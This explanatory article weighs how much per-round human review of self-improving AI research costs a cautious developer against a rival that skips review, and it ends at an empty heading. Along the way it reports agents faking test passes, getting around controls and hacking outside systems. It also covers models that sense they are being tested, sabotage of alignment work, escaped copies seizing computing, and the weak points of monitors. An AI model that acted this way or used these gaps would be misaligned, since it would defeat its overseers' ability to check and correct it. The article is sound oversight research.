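# Human review of self-improving AI and the speed advantage of an unrestrained rival

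## The research loop and the two developers being compared

AI companies now use AI systems to do part of the research for the next generation of AI systems. If AI comes to do most of that work, each system will build its own successor, and progress could become much faster. A developer worried about this can require people to check each new system before it starts work on the next one. Checking takes time, which a rival that skips the checks can spend on research. A developer in front therefore has to consider how much of its lead it will lose by checking.

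In this example, which uses invented numbers, a cautious developer has the best AI system in the world. The system needs eight weeks to produce a better successor, and people then need four weeks to check the successor before it may do any research. A challenger with the same number of chips also needs eight weeks per successor, but it lets each one start research immediately. In 24 weeks, the cautious developer completes two rounds and the challenger completes three. If each round doubles the efficiency of the software and the cautious developer starts three doublings ahead, the challenger catches up after 72 weeks.

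That simple calculation is probably wrong because it uses the same eight weeks of research for both developers in every round. The cautious developer has the better AI researchers, at least at the start. If they needed only four weeks where the challenger's needed eight, both developers would finish a round every eight weeks, even with the cautious developer's four-week check, and the lead would hold.

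### One round of AI development

The research loop is the cycle in which AI systems do AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems do the next research. One pass through it is a round, which goes roughly like this:

1. A researcher, human or AI, picks a problem and proposes a change, say a new way to filter training data.
2. Someone writes the code that the change needs.
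3. The developer tries the change in experiments, usually on small models, and compares the results with the old method.
4. The changes that worked go together into one large training run, which produces a new model.
5. The developer evaluates the new model: what it can do, and whether it misbehaves.
6. The new system takes over from the old one as the research workforce.

There is no agreed breakdown of these steps. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and fix bugs. Companies often give a new model to their own researchers before they release it, so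 the handover is mostly hidden from the public. Release dates are therefore a poor guide to how many rounds a company has completed.

AI has made the most progress on the engineers' work. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. For the experiment step, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speedups depend on how much room for improvement the starting code had, so they are a poor guide to how much faster a real training run would go,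 but comparing one model with the next is fair. Claude also helps to keep large runs going. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

Choosing what to work on is harder to hand over. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and let them design every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. In another test, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked its models what they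 would have done next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. That figure overstates the model's judgment because the test included only human mistakes. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's September 2026 figures for AI involvement in its AI research and development, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). In August Claude "led" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, or AL4, means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction,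 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

All of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them, and Fortune (2026) noted in June that Anthropic was preparing to go public. An outside test gave a less favorable result. A November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the AI research institute Epoch AI, covers six models that tried real tasks from Epoch's own office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

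### Software progress, effective compute and the lead

Software progress means gains from better algorithms, data and training methods while the number of chips stays the same. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure the algorithmic part by how much computing a developer needs to train a model to a fixed level. Efficiency doubles when that amount halves. The computing needed to reach the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years, or one every nine months. This measure is crude because it covers only how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues say that a fuller account would include what the finished model can do.

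Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. A leading developer with 100,000 chips and software eight times as efficient as an earlier baseline has as much effective compute as 800,000 chips running the baseline software. To match it, a challenger with 10,000 of the same chips would need software 80 times as efficient as the baseline. That is ten times as efficient as the leader's software, or a little over three doublings ahead.

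A lead is how far one developer is ahead of the other. People usually state it in months, but the number of months depends on which developer's speed is used. In the opening case, the challenger needs 24 weeks to reach the cautious developer's present level, which makes the lead about five and a half months. The cautious developer passed the challenger's present level 36 weeks ago, which makes the same lead more than eight months. Measuring in doublings of software efficiency avoids this problem and gives a lead of three doublings. Review time is the wait in each round while people check the results. In this case it is four weeks, a third of the cautious developer's round.

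Recursive self-improvement is the research loop running with AI doing most or all of the work of designing its successors. Some writers apply the term to any technology that helps to improve itself, which would include nearly every tool, while Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its successor fully on its own. By all but the loosest definition, a company whose AI leads 26% of the research has not reached recursive self-improvement. Reaching it would not guarantee runaway progress, because even a fully automated loop could slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

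### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

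Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson argued on their blog about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that builds tools to help it build better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and comes out only when it can dominate most industries. He asked why anyone would believe such a business plan, and offered Douglas Engelbart's work as the nearest real example. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could improve the work of the people who improve computers. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing any competitors.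 Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had a fixed part, the human brain. Science and writing help people think, but no inventor has rewritten their own brain. An AI that could understand and rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part, so each improvement could speed up the next. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting a leap in capability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hanson answered that this rested on a new, untested theory that did not yet account for how unequal the winners and losers would be. He listed factors that widen the gap between competitors, such as past wins that help a firm win again, and factors that narrow it, such as leaks that let rivals copy the best.

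The evidence since then does not settle the matter for either of them. Anthropic describes most AI progress as incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which is close to Hanson's thousands of small insights. But Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so a single company may now be able to run something like Hanson's large community on its own.

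Both men were arguing about a front-runner that leaves everyone else behind. With a review requirement, the project that pulls away could instead be one that started behind and skipped the review, a possibility they did not dwell on. If Hanson was right about leaks and small insights, no closed project gets far ahead, whether or not it is careful, and the cautious developer loses less ground by waiting for review.

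### Why a developer would check every round

An AI system that does research writes its successor's training code, filters the data, builds practice tasks and grades the answers. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. A flaw in the system can pass to its successor through any of this work, and the successor then builds the next system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the worry that AI systems could deliberately sabotage experiments on alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend, or poison the training of later systems. Anthropic worries that even without intent, the occasional misbehaviour of present models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

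Later systems would also be harder to correct. Toner and colleagues expect a heavily automated research process to produce fewer outputs that people can read and to leave less time for reading them. If a flaw enters in round two and people find it in round six, the developer also has four further generations that it cannot trust, and perhaps testing tools that those generations wrote.

This argument is still a forecast, since no developer has run the loop with AI fully in charge. There is some evidence that present agents do things their makers did not want. Fortune reported in September 2026 that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. That shows poor control of one generation, but it is weaker evidence about what passes to the next. Anthropic allows that models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to solve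 alignment problems that people have not solved. Human review would then mostly waste time, but a developer would have to look closely at its systems to know that it was in this situation.

### Three kinds of challenger

An escaped copy of the leader's own model is the challenger that starts closest to the leader. When it escapes, it is as capable as the model it was copied from, which may still be the best system the leader allows to do research if people are still checking the successor. The copy lacks chips, and perhaps the training code and data. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that takes over the poorly defended computing power on the Internet and then defends it against other AIs. An escaped copy would need to do something similar before it could run the loop at any scale.

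A rogue could also grow out of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to run and modify. It would not need to escape, but it would start with no more ability than the best published model. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. These figures come from a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer, and the gap in research ability could be much larger.

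Both kinds of rogue raise a problem that Byrnes (2022) described for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* argues that well-behaved AGIs would in many scenarios fail to stop an out-of-control one, partly because attack may be easier than defence and because people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act. A review requirement restricts well-behaved AI for the second reason.

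A reckless company or state is a more ordinary rival. It has its own staff, money and chips, and it can learn from the leader's papers and products. Anthropic worries about slowing down mainly because of this kind of rival. It says a slowdown that lets the least cautious actors catch up could leave everyone less safe, and a developer that carries on in secret while others pause could inherit the lead. It adds that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Such a rival may still be short of computing. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. A developer confined to the smaller site would need nearly four extra doublings of software efficiency to match the effective compute of the larger one. The Inner Mongolia site is only part of China's total supply.

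Whether any of these challengers overtakes the cautious developer depends on how much of each round review takes up, how strong the loop is and how many chips the challenger has. Anthropic already reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much code. The loop is strong if better AI researchers find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find, a balance economists measure with the returns to software research, or r. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the feedback is getting stronger but is still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration. Chips limit how many experiments a developer can run at once, so a challenger with a tenth of the leader's computing power may get through its rounds slowly even without human review.

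## What human review of each round involves

Developers can mean very different things when they say that people supervise their AI research. By Anthropic's definition, when Claude leads a task, a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the person can do this without understanding the work. One developer could have people read every line of code before it runs, while another could have them skim a weekly AI-written summary. Both would be supervising, but the first would wait much longer for review in each round.

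Current figures do little to distinguish these cases. Anthropic's 26% figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. The index therefore relies on Claude's judgment of its own share of the work, and on whatever people wrote down.

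OpenAI counts how often people have to step in. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. But Bodkin and colleagues note that a person may step in because the output failed, without understanding the code behind it. They add that neither company has proposed a level at which its figures would trigger limits.

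### Approving every code change

Software teams already try to work this way. A programmer submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. Each wait may be short, but automated research produces many changes. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this overstates the gain in useful output because lines of code measure quantity, but a reviewer's workload grows with quantity. If an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading eight times as much with the same care would fill a working day. Anthropic already calls review a bottleneck and expects its staff eventually to stop writing code and only review it.

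He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured what this does to review at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company set no limit on their spending on AI tools. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers took up AI in different months, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after. To account for other changes at the company, they used colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months as a comparison group.

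Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers' more cautious estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase, since some of the rise was common to everyone. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests had no human review.

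Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. The true delay was probably longer, because late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically.

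Open-source projects seem to show the opposite. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median agent-written pull request merged faster than the median human one in every month of the study. The projects that merge without review appear to choose by risk, since they skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. The faster merges may not conflict with the findings of He and colleagues, who compared similar changes, because the open-source medians mix easy changes with hard ones.

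The customer-support company is a poor stand-in for an AI developer because its mistakes are easier to notice. If a feature breaks, a customer complains and someone reverses the change. If an AI agent adds bad training data, the effect might not show until the next model is in use, and nobody may connect the two. The company was also free to reduce review, which a cautious developer has promised not to do. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens to review under pressure than of how long full review would take. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline closer to AI research. Leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and the rate of comments was far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents.

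Even perfect code review would miss flaws that appear only in the trained model, because a model's behavior develops during training and nobody can yet predict it by reading the code.

### How much there is to read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated how far behind people would fall if they tried to read everything, including the agents' reasoning. The estimate assumes 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word). That comes to about 860 billion tokens a day, which Lermen rounds to a trillion.

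If 1,000 full-time reviewers each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, they would get through 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day, which Lermen rounds to 100 million. The agents write about 10,000 times as much as the reviewers can read. If a token is three-quarters of a word, all 1,000 reviewers would need about 20 years to read one day's output. Lermen also expects the gap to grow. If the world's AI computing keeps doubling every seven months and the number of agents grows with it, the ratio will reach about a million to one in four years, even if each agent works no faster.

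The number of agents is realistic, since Anthropic was already running about 30,000 at once in August. The speed is more doubtful, because it assumes that agents write without a break, or that other agents use the computing power whenever one is waiting for an experiment. A reviewer also does not need to read every step of the reasoning to judge the result. If agents instead averaged 50 tokens a second and 1% of what they wrote ended up in code or reports, people would have about 320 million words a day to review. A team of 1,000 reviewers could read 86 million, or about a quarter of that.

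Both of those numbers are invented, and people read code more slowly than prose, so the real shortfall could be much larger. But the result depends heavily on what counts as review. By Lermen's estimate, people could not read everything, but they might be able to approve all the finished work if the developer hired several thousand reviewers or ran fewer agents. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, recommends the second option when one part of a process speeds up and the next cannot. His example is the open-source project Pi, whose maintainers automatically close pull requests from people they do not trust. For a cautious developer, producing less for people to review means running the research loop more slowly.

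The reading speed also holds only if reviewers stay alert. Lermen expects them to check less carefully after the first few rounds turn up no problems, as people do with other automated systems. The silent approvals at the customer-support company are consistent with this, although overwork would also explain them.

### Approving experiments and training runs

People could approve each experiment before it uses any computing time, without reviewing the code. How long this takes them depends on the size of the experiments. In Anthropic's April 2026 test of weak models supervising stronger ones, the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. If a person had spent ten minutes approving the next step after every hour of an agent's work, the approvals would have taken about 133 hours. The two human researchers spent a week on the same problem, perhaps 80 hours in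 total. Approving every small experiment could therefore take people longer than doing some research themselves, although in this case the agents got much further.

Approving only the large training runs adds much less delay. Each round ends in one such run, so a team that spends two days reviewing the plan makes the round two days longer. People are also well suited to this decision for now, because choosing what to work on is still hard to hand over to AI.

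In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". A signature on each training run might satisfy the wording, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person does not understand what they are approving. The person who signs off a plan also does not see whether the agent followed it. AI agents have left work unfinished, faked their way past failing tests and got around system controls. An experiment with a sensible plan could still return a false result, which the next experiment would build on.

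### Examining each successor before it does research

In this arrangement the AI systems can do a whole round of research without waiting. When the successor is ready, people test it, as in the four-week check in the opening example, and it is not allowed to start research until they finish. The outcome could be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Here, that context would be research inside the company, where the successor might have access to training code and large amounts of computing. Bodkin and colleagues report that researchers have set out how a developer could argue that its controls make it safe to use a powerful model that might be misaligned, but that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

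Present reviews often come later than this, or leave out research use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. A check at release is too late for the research loop because companies use new models internally first. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows that outside checks can also come too late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its conclusions apply to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and it was still reviewing the report in late April. Anthropic's research teams had been using the stronger Mythos Preview since at least March. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

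A rule could close this gap. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and others for a mandatory lag before a developer may use a new model for AI research. They also describe Brundage and others' scale of audits, in which all but the lowest level require outside auditors to spend months inside the company. A three-month audit would last as long as the cautious developer's whole round in the opening example. Auditors could do much of the work during the research, since an audit also covers the company's security and management, but they could not test a successor before it existed.

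The safety pauses of 2026 give a rough idea of how long developers have stopped. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* notes that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September the Associated Press reported another pause at OpenAI, which the company said would last until it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

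These pauses were about as long as the four weeks in the example, but they followed incidents, and the developer spent them finding out what went wrong and repairing its controls. A routine review begins when a successor is ready and may find nothing to repair. Pausing some kinds of training also lets other research continue, while the rule in the example holds up the whole next round. Review could therefore take less time than these pauses and still slow a developer more, because it happens every round.

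Above all, testing can miss a model that behaves well because it is being watched. Lermen cites tests of Mythos Preview in which researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that it was aware of being tested in 29% of transcripts, though it said so in only about 1%. When they suppressed the internal signal of this awareness, misbehavior increased modestly. A model could therefore do well in four weeks of tests and act differently once it started research, and extra weeks of the same tests would not help much.

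### Auditing a sample

People could also examine a small part of the work in depth and let the rest go ahead. Bodkin and colleagues propose a version that tests the staff, which they compare to a thesis defense. Independent auditors follow the research and pick out a contribution, such as an experiment, a change to the training recipe or a new dataset. Hundreds of agents may have worked on it, but the people who directed them and accepted the results must explain it to the auditors in a meeting, without help from AI. Between them, the staff must have in-depth knowledge of the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work. They must also be familiar with the findings and the analysis. The auditors do not expect them to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can.

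A team that fails an audit must stop work on the contribution, and on any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release and must withdraw the affected releases. The process adds little time to research that the auditors never pick, and much more for a team that fails. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more carefully if they might have to defend the work, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions relied less blindly on automation.

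Sampling is better at finding recurring problems than a single hidden flaw. Suppose auditors examine 20 of a round's 1,000 contributions. If staff do not understand one contribution in five, the auditors have about a 99% chance of picking at least one of those. If an AI system has sabotaged just one contribution, they have a 2% chance of picking it, and they might miss the sabotage even then. One bad dataset could be enough to affect the successor, so a cautious developer that is mainly worried about sabotage would need to select the riskiest contributions for audit or check all of them in some other way.

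### Letting AI reviewers read everything

AI systems can read as fast as other AI systems write, so a developer could have them review all the work and send people only summaries and suspicious cases. Anthropic already does part of this. According to Mint, a monitor checks every action by the company's agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Another system reads transcripts afterwards, and each week it marks about 100,000 for further automated checks and sends about 50 to people.

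A few seconds per action adds almost no time to a round. But these systems look for dangerous behavior, which is a narrower job than deciding whether an experiment was sound or a successor is safe. People also do very little of the checking, since a person sees about one in every 2,000 transcripts that the system marks.

OpenAI researchers also say that people now read less of the code themselves. Daniel Selsam, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another researcher, who posts as roon, says that staff have little choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first one wrote, and that people were still reading the code only one or two generations earlier. Open-source projects show a similar pattern. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600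 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a comment. Where there was a review, agents wrote 72% of the comments.

AI reviewers can add to human review by finding bugs that people miss. Anthropic has Claude check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, all of which its engineers had missed. This is much weaker evidence for replacing human reviewers, because the other two-thirds would still have got through, and the analysis did not cover bugs that people caught and Claude might have missed.

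Ronacher thinks review will remain the bottleneck even so. He argues that if a machine writes the code, a machine should review it at the same time, so whatever reaches a person has already passed the machine's check. On this view, AI review becomes part of writing the code, and a person still has to review it afterward. A developer saves the time human review takes only if it decides that people no longer need to look. The customer-support company decided this for some of its changes, and review got faster for those.

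Whether a cautious developer could safely make the same decision depends on how much it can trust the reviewers. Lermen points out that a reliable AI overseer is one of the things alignment research is trying to produce. A reviewer that is a copy of the system it checks may share its flaws. An older model that people have already examined might be safer, but it would have to judge a successor more capable than itself. Anthropic gave its agents a similar problem in April, and their solution did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

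AI reviewers are also easier to trust when they can read the reasoning of the system they check. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, and a monitor can search it for signs of bad intent. Lermen warns that this may not last. Models do not always write down what drives their answers, and their written reasoning becomes less faithful as they grow larger and more capable. Researchers are also developing models that reason without words, and an AI system told to make its successor more efficient might adopt that method. A round that improved the software could then leave the AI reviewers less able to check the next round, and people would have to do more of the checking themselves or accept less checking.

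Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others that a company should test its reviewers by ordering an AI system to sabotage the company's research, for example by spoiling experiments, and seeing whether its usual oversight catches the sabotage. The company would learn how often the reviewers miss the kinds of sabotage it thought to try, and could keep people checking the work where reviewers miss the most.

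## How a review step slows the loop

The checks a developer might require range from a signature on each training run to an audit lasting months. A check of a given length slows the loop proportionally more when the rest of the round is shorter, and AI is shortening the rest of the round.

### Round length with and without review

Suppose that the research in one round would take people w days, that AI systems do it s times faster, and that people then need h days to check the result. The length of the round is

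round length = w/s + h

A challenger that skips the check needs only w/s days. With invented values of 180 days for w and 14 days for h, the rounds compare like this:

| AI speed-up (s) | Round without review | Round with review | Speed of the unreviewed loop relative to the reviewed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 days | 194 days | 1.08 times |
| 10 | 18 days | 32 days | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 1.8 days | 15.8 days | 8.8 times |

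The review takes two weeks in every row. It adds about 8% to a round at human speed, but when AI works 100 times faster, it takes up almost nine-tenths of the round. The challenger would then finish about 200 rounds a year and the cautious developer 23. Even if the AI work took no time, the cautious developer could finish only 26 rounds a year.

This is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Raising s from 10 to 100 makes the unreviewed loop ten times faster but only doubles the speed of the reviewed one. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, apply the law to AI research in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They argue that each further step a company hands over to AI speeds up the research more than the last, so keeping people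 involved sacrifices more and more speed. In the example, cutting the review from 14 days to seven speeds up the loop by 4% at human speed and by 80% when s is 100. To keep the challenger's advantage at 1.08 in the bottom row, people would have to finish the whole review in a little over three hours.

AI research today is probably much closer to the top of the table than the bottom. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a METR report that found Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that the company's internal use of AI had probably contributed. If s is between two and four, the unreviewed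 loop is about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as one with a 14-day review. The fourfold and twofold figures don't measure the length of a whole round, so this range is only a rough guide.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If nothing else held a session up, removing the wait would make it five times as fast. That probably exaggerates the effect on research, because a person can leave one session waiting while directing another. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The study has better evidence that people are short of attention. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical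 staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

The formula treats review time as fixed, but it may grow with the amount of work. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. People at Anthropic examine about 50 flagged transcripts a week, and at that rate clearing the flags would take about two years. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, but an urgent response can still take hours. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. That is almost as long as the three-hour check in the earlier example, which would have to cover an entire successor.

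In other ways, the formula overstates the time lost to review. The cautious developer can keep using its chips during the review, because the previous system, which people have already checked, can continue the research. If the successor works twice as fast, the previous system does in 14 days what the successor would have done in seven, so the developer loses seven days of research instead of 14. If the successor is only 10% faster, the developer loses little more than a day. The developer therefore loses more time when each round brings a larger improvement.

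Some steps also take both developers the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Suppose training and experiments add 30 days to each round, and AI researchers cannot shorten that time. With s at 100, a round lasts 31.8 days without review and 45.8 days with it, so the unreviewed loop is 1.4 times as fast instead of 8.8 times.

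### How delay affects a loop that feeds on itself

The cycle-time formula counts rounds, but it leaves out the fact that a better system speeds up the research that follows. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this feedback with a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results from it. Review time would be part of that delay, along with training and testing. Research does not stop during the delay in this model. It continues, without the benefit of the latest improvements. Four quantities matter:

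- a, the recursive gain, is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research if nothing gets in the way.
- χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing and review and reaches the successor.
- σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder as AI improves, which Burtsev calls hardening.
- τ (tau) is the delay.

The first three combine into a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

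R works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If χ is 0.8, a is 3 and σ is 2, then R is 1.2, and a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If R is below 1, the effect fades. R differs from r, the returns to software research, although both have a threshold at 1. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues found a closely related condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

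A review that only adds time does not change R. If each improvement leads to a larger one, it will do so whether the next one takes a month or a year to arrive, so the delay cannot turn a self-amplifying loop into one that fades.

It can make the loop grow much more slowly. The growth rate of a small extra improvement, λ (lambda), satisfies

λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ)

where v is the present speed of progress, so that vσ is how fast research gets harder per year. More staff or chips can push v up, and λ rises with it, but λ can never exceed ln R / τ, the natural logarithm of R divided by the delay. Doubling the delay halves that ceiling.

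The effect of the delay depends on how close the loop is to the ceiling. Suppose R = 1.2 and research is slow, with vσ at 0.2 a year, so that without any feedback from better AI, research productivity would halve in about three and a half years. Doubling the delay from six months to a year then cuts the growth rate only from 0.036 to 0.032 a year, or about 10%, because the loop is slow anyway.

If research is 100 times faster, vσ is 20, and without feedback productivity would halve in less than two weeks. The same doubling of the delay then roughly halves the growth rate, from 0.33 to 0.17 a year. An extra improvement that would have doubled in two years takes four years to double.

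A two-week review is a small part of a six-month delay, so adding it to the fast case lowers the growth rate by about 7%. If faster AI had already cut the rest of the delay to two weeks, the same review would lower the growth rate by about 31%, and by almost half at still higher research speeds. In both models, review slows progress more when the other steps get shorter and it does not.

Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say which case is realistic. The values of R and vσ here are only examples, and Burtsev calls the paper's own parameters illustrative because existing evidence is not enough to estimate a, χ and σ separately. Fast progress alone does not show whether R is above 1, so Burtsev identifies the quantities a developer would have to measure.

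R can also change over time. Burtsev assumes that research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what current methods allow, so R eventually falls below 1 and the amplification ends. In the simulation with the strongest feedback, AI reaches a level that stands for AGI after four and a half years and a superintelligent level about five months later. Without feedback, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years. The simulation assumes that an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, which is longer than the five-month step. If review made up most of that delay, people could still be checking one system when a far more capable one arrived. Stopping all research during review would prevent this, but it would bring back the full slowdown shown in the cycle-time table.

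A shorter delay does not guarantee faster progress, either. Burtsev compares three closed laboratories that share little with three open ones that share a lot. The closed laboratories have a shorter delay (0.3 years against 0.5) and put more effort into research, but they take 6.1 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, while the open ones take 2.8. Each open laboratory has an R below 1 on its own, but improvements from the others make up the difference. If this is right, a challenger could speed up by learning from the cautious developer's published results while that developer did the reviewing.

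### Checking several rounds at once

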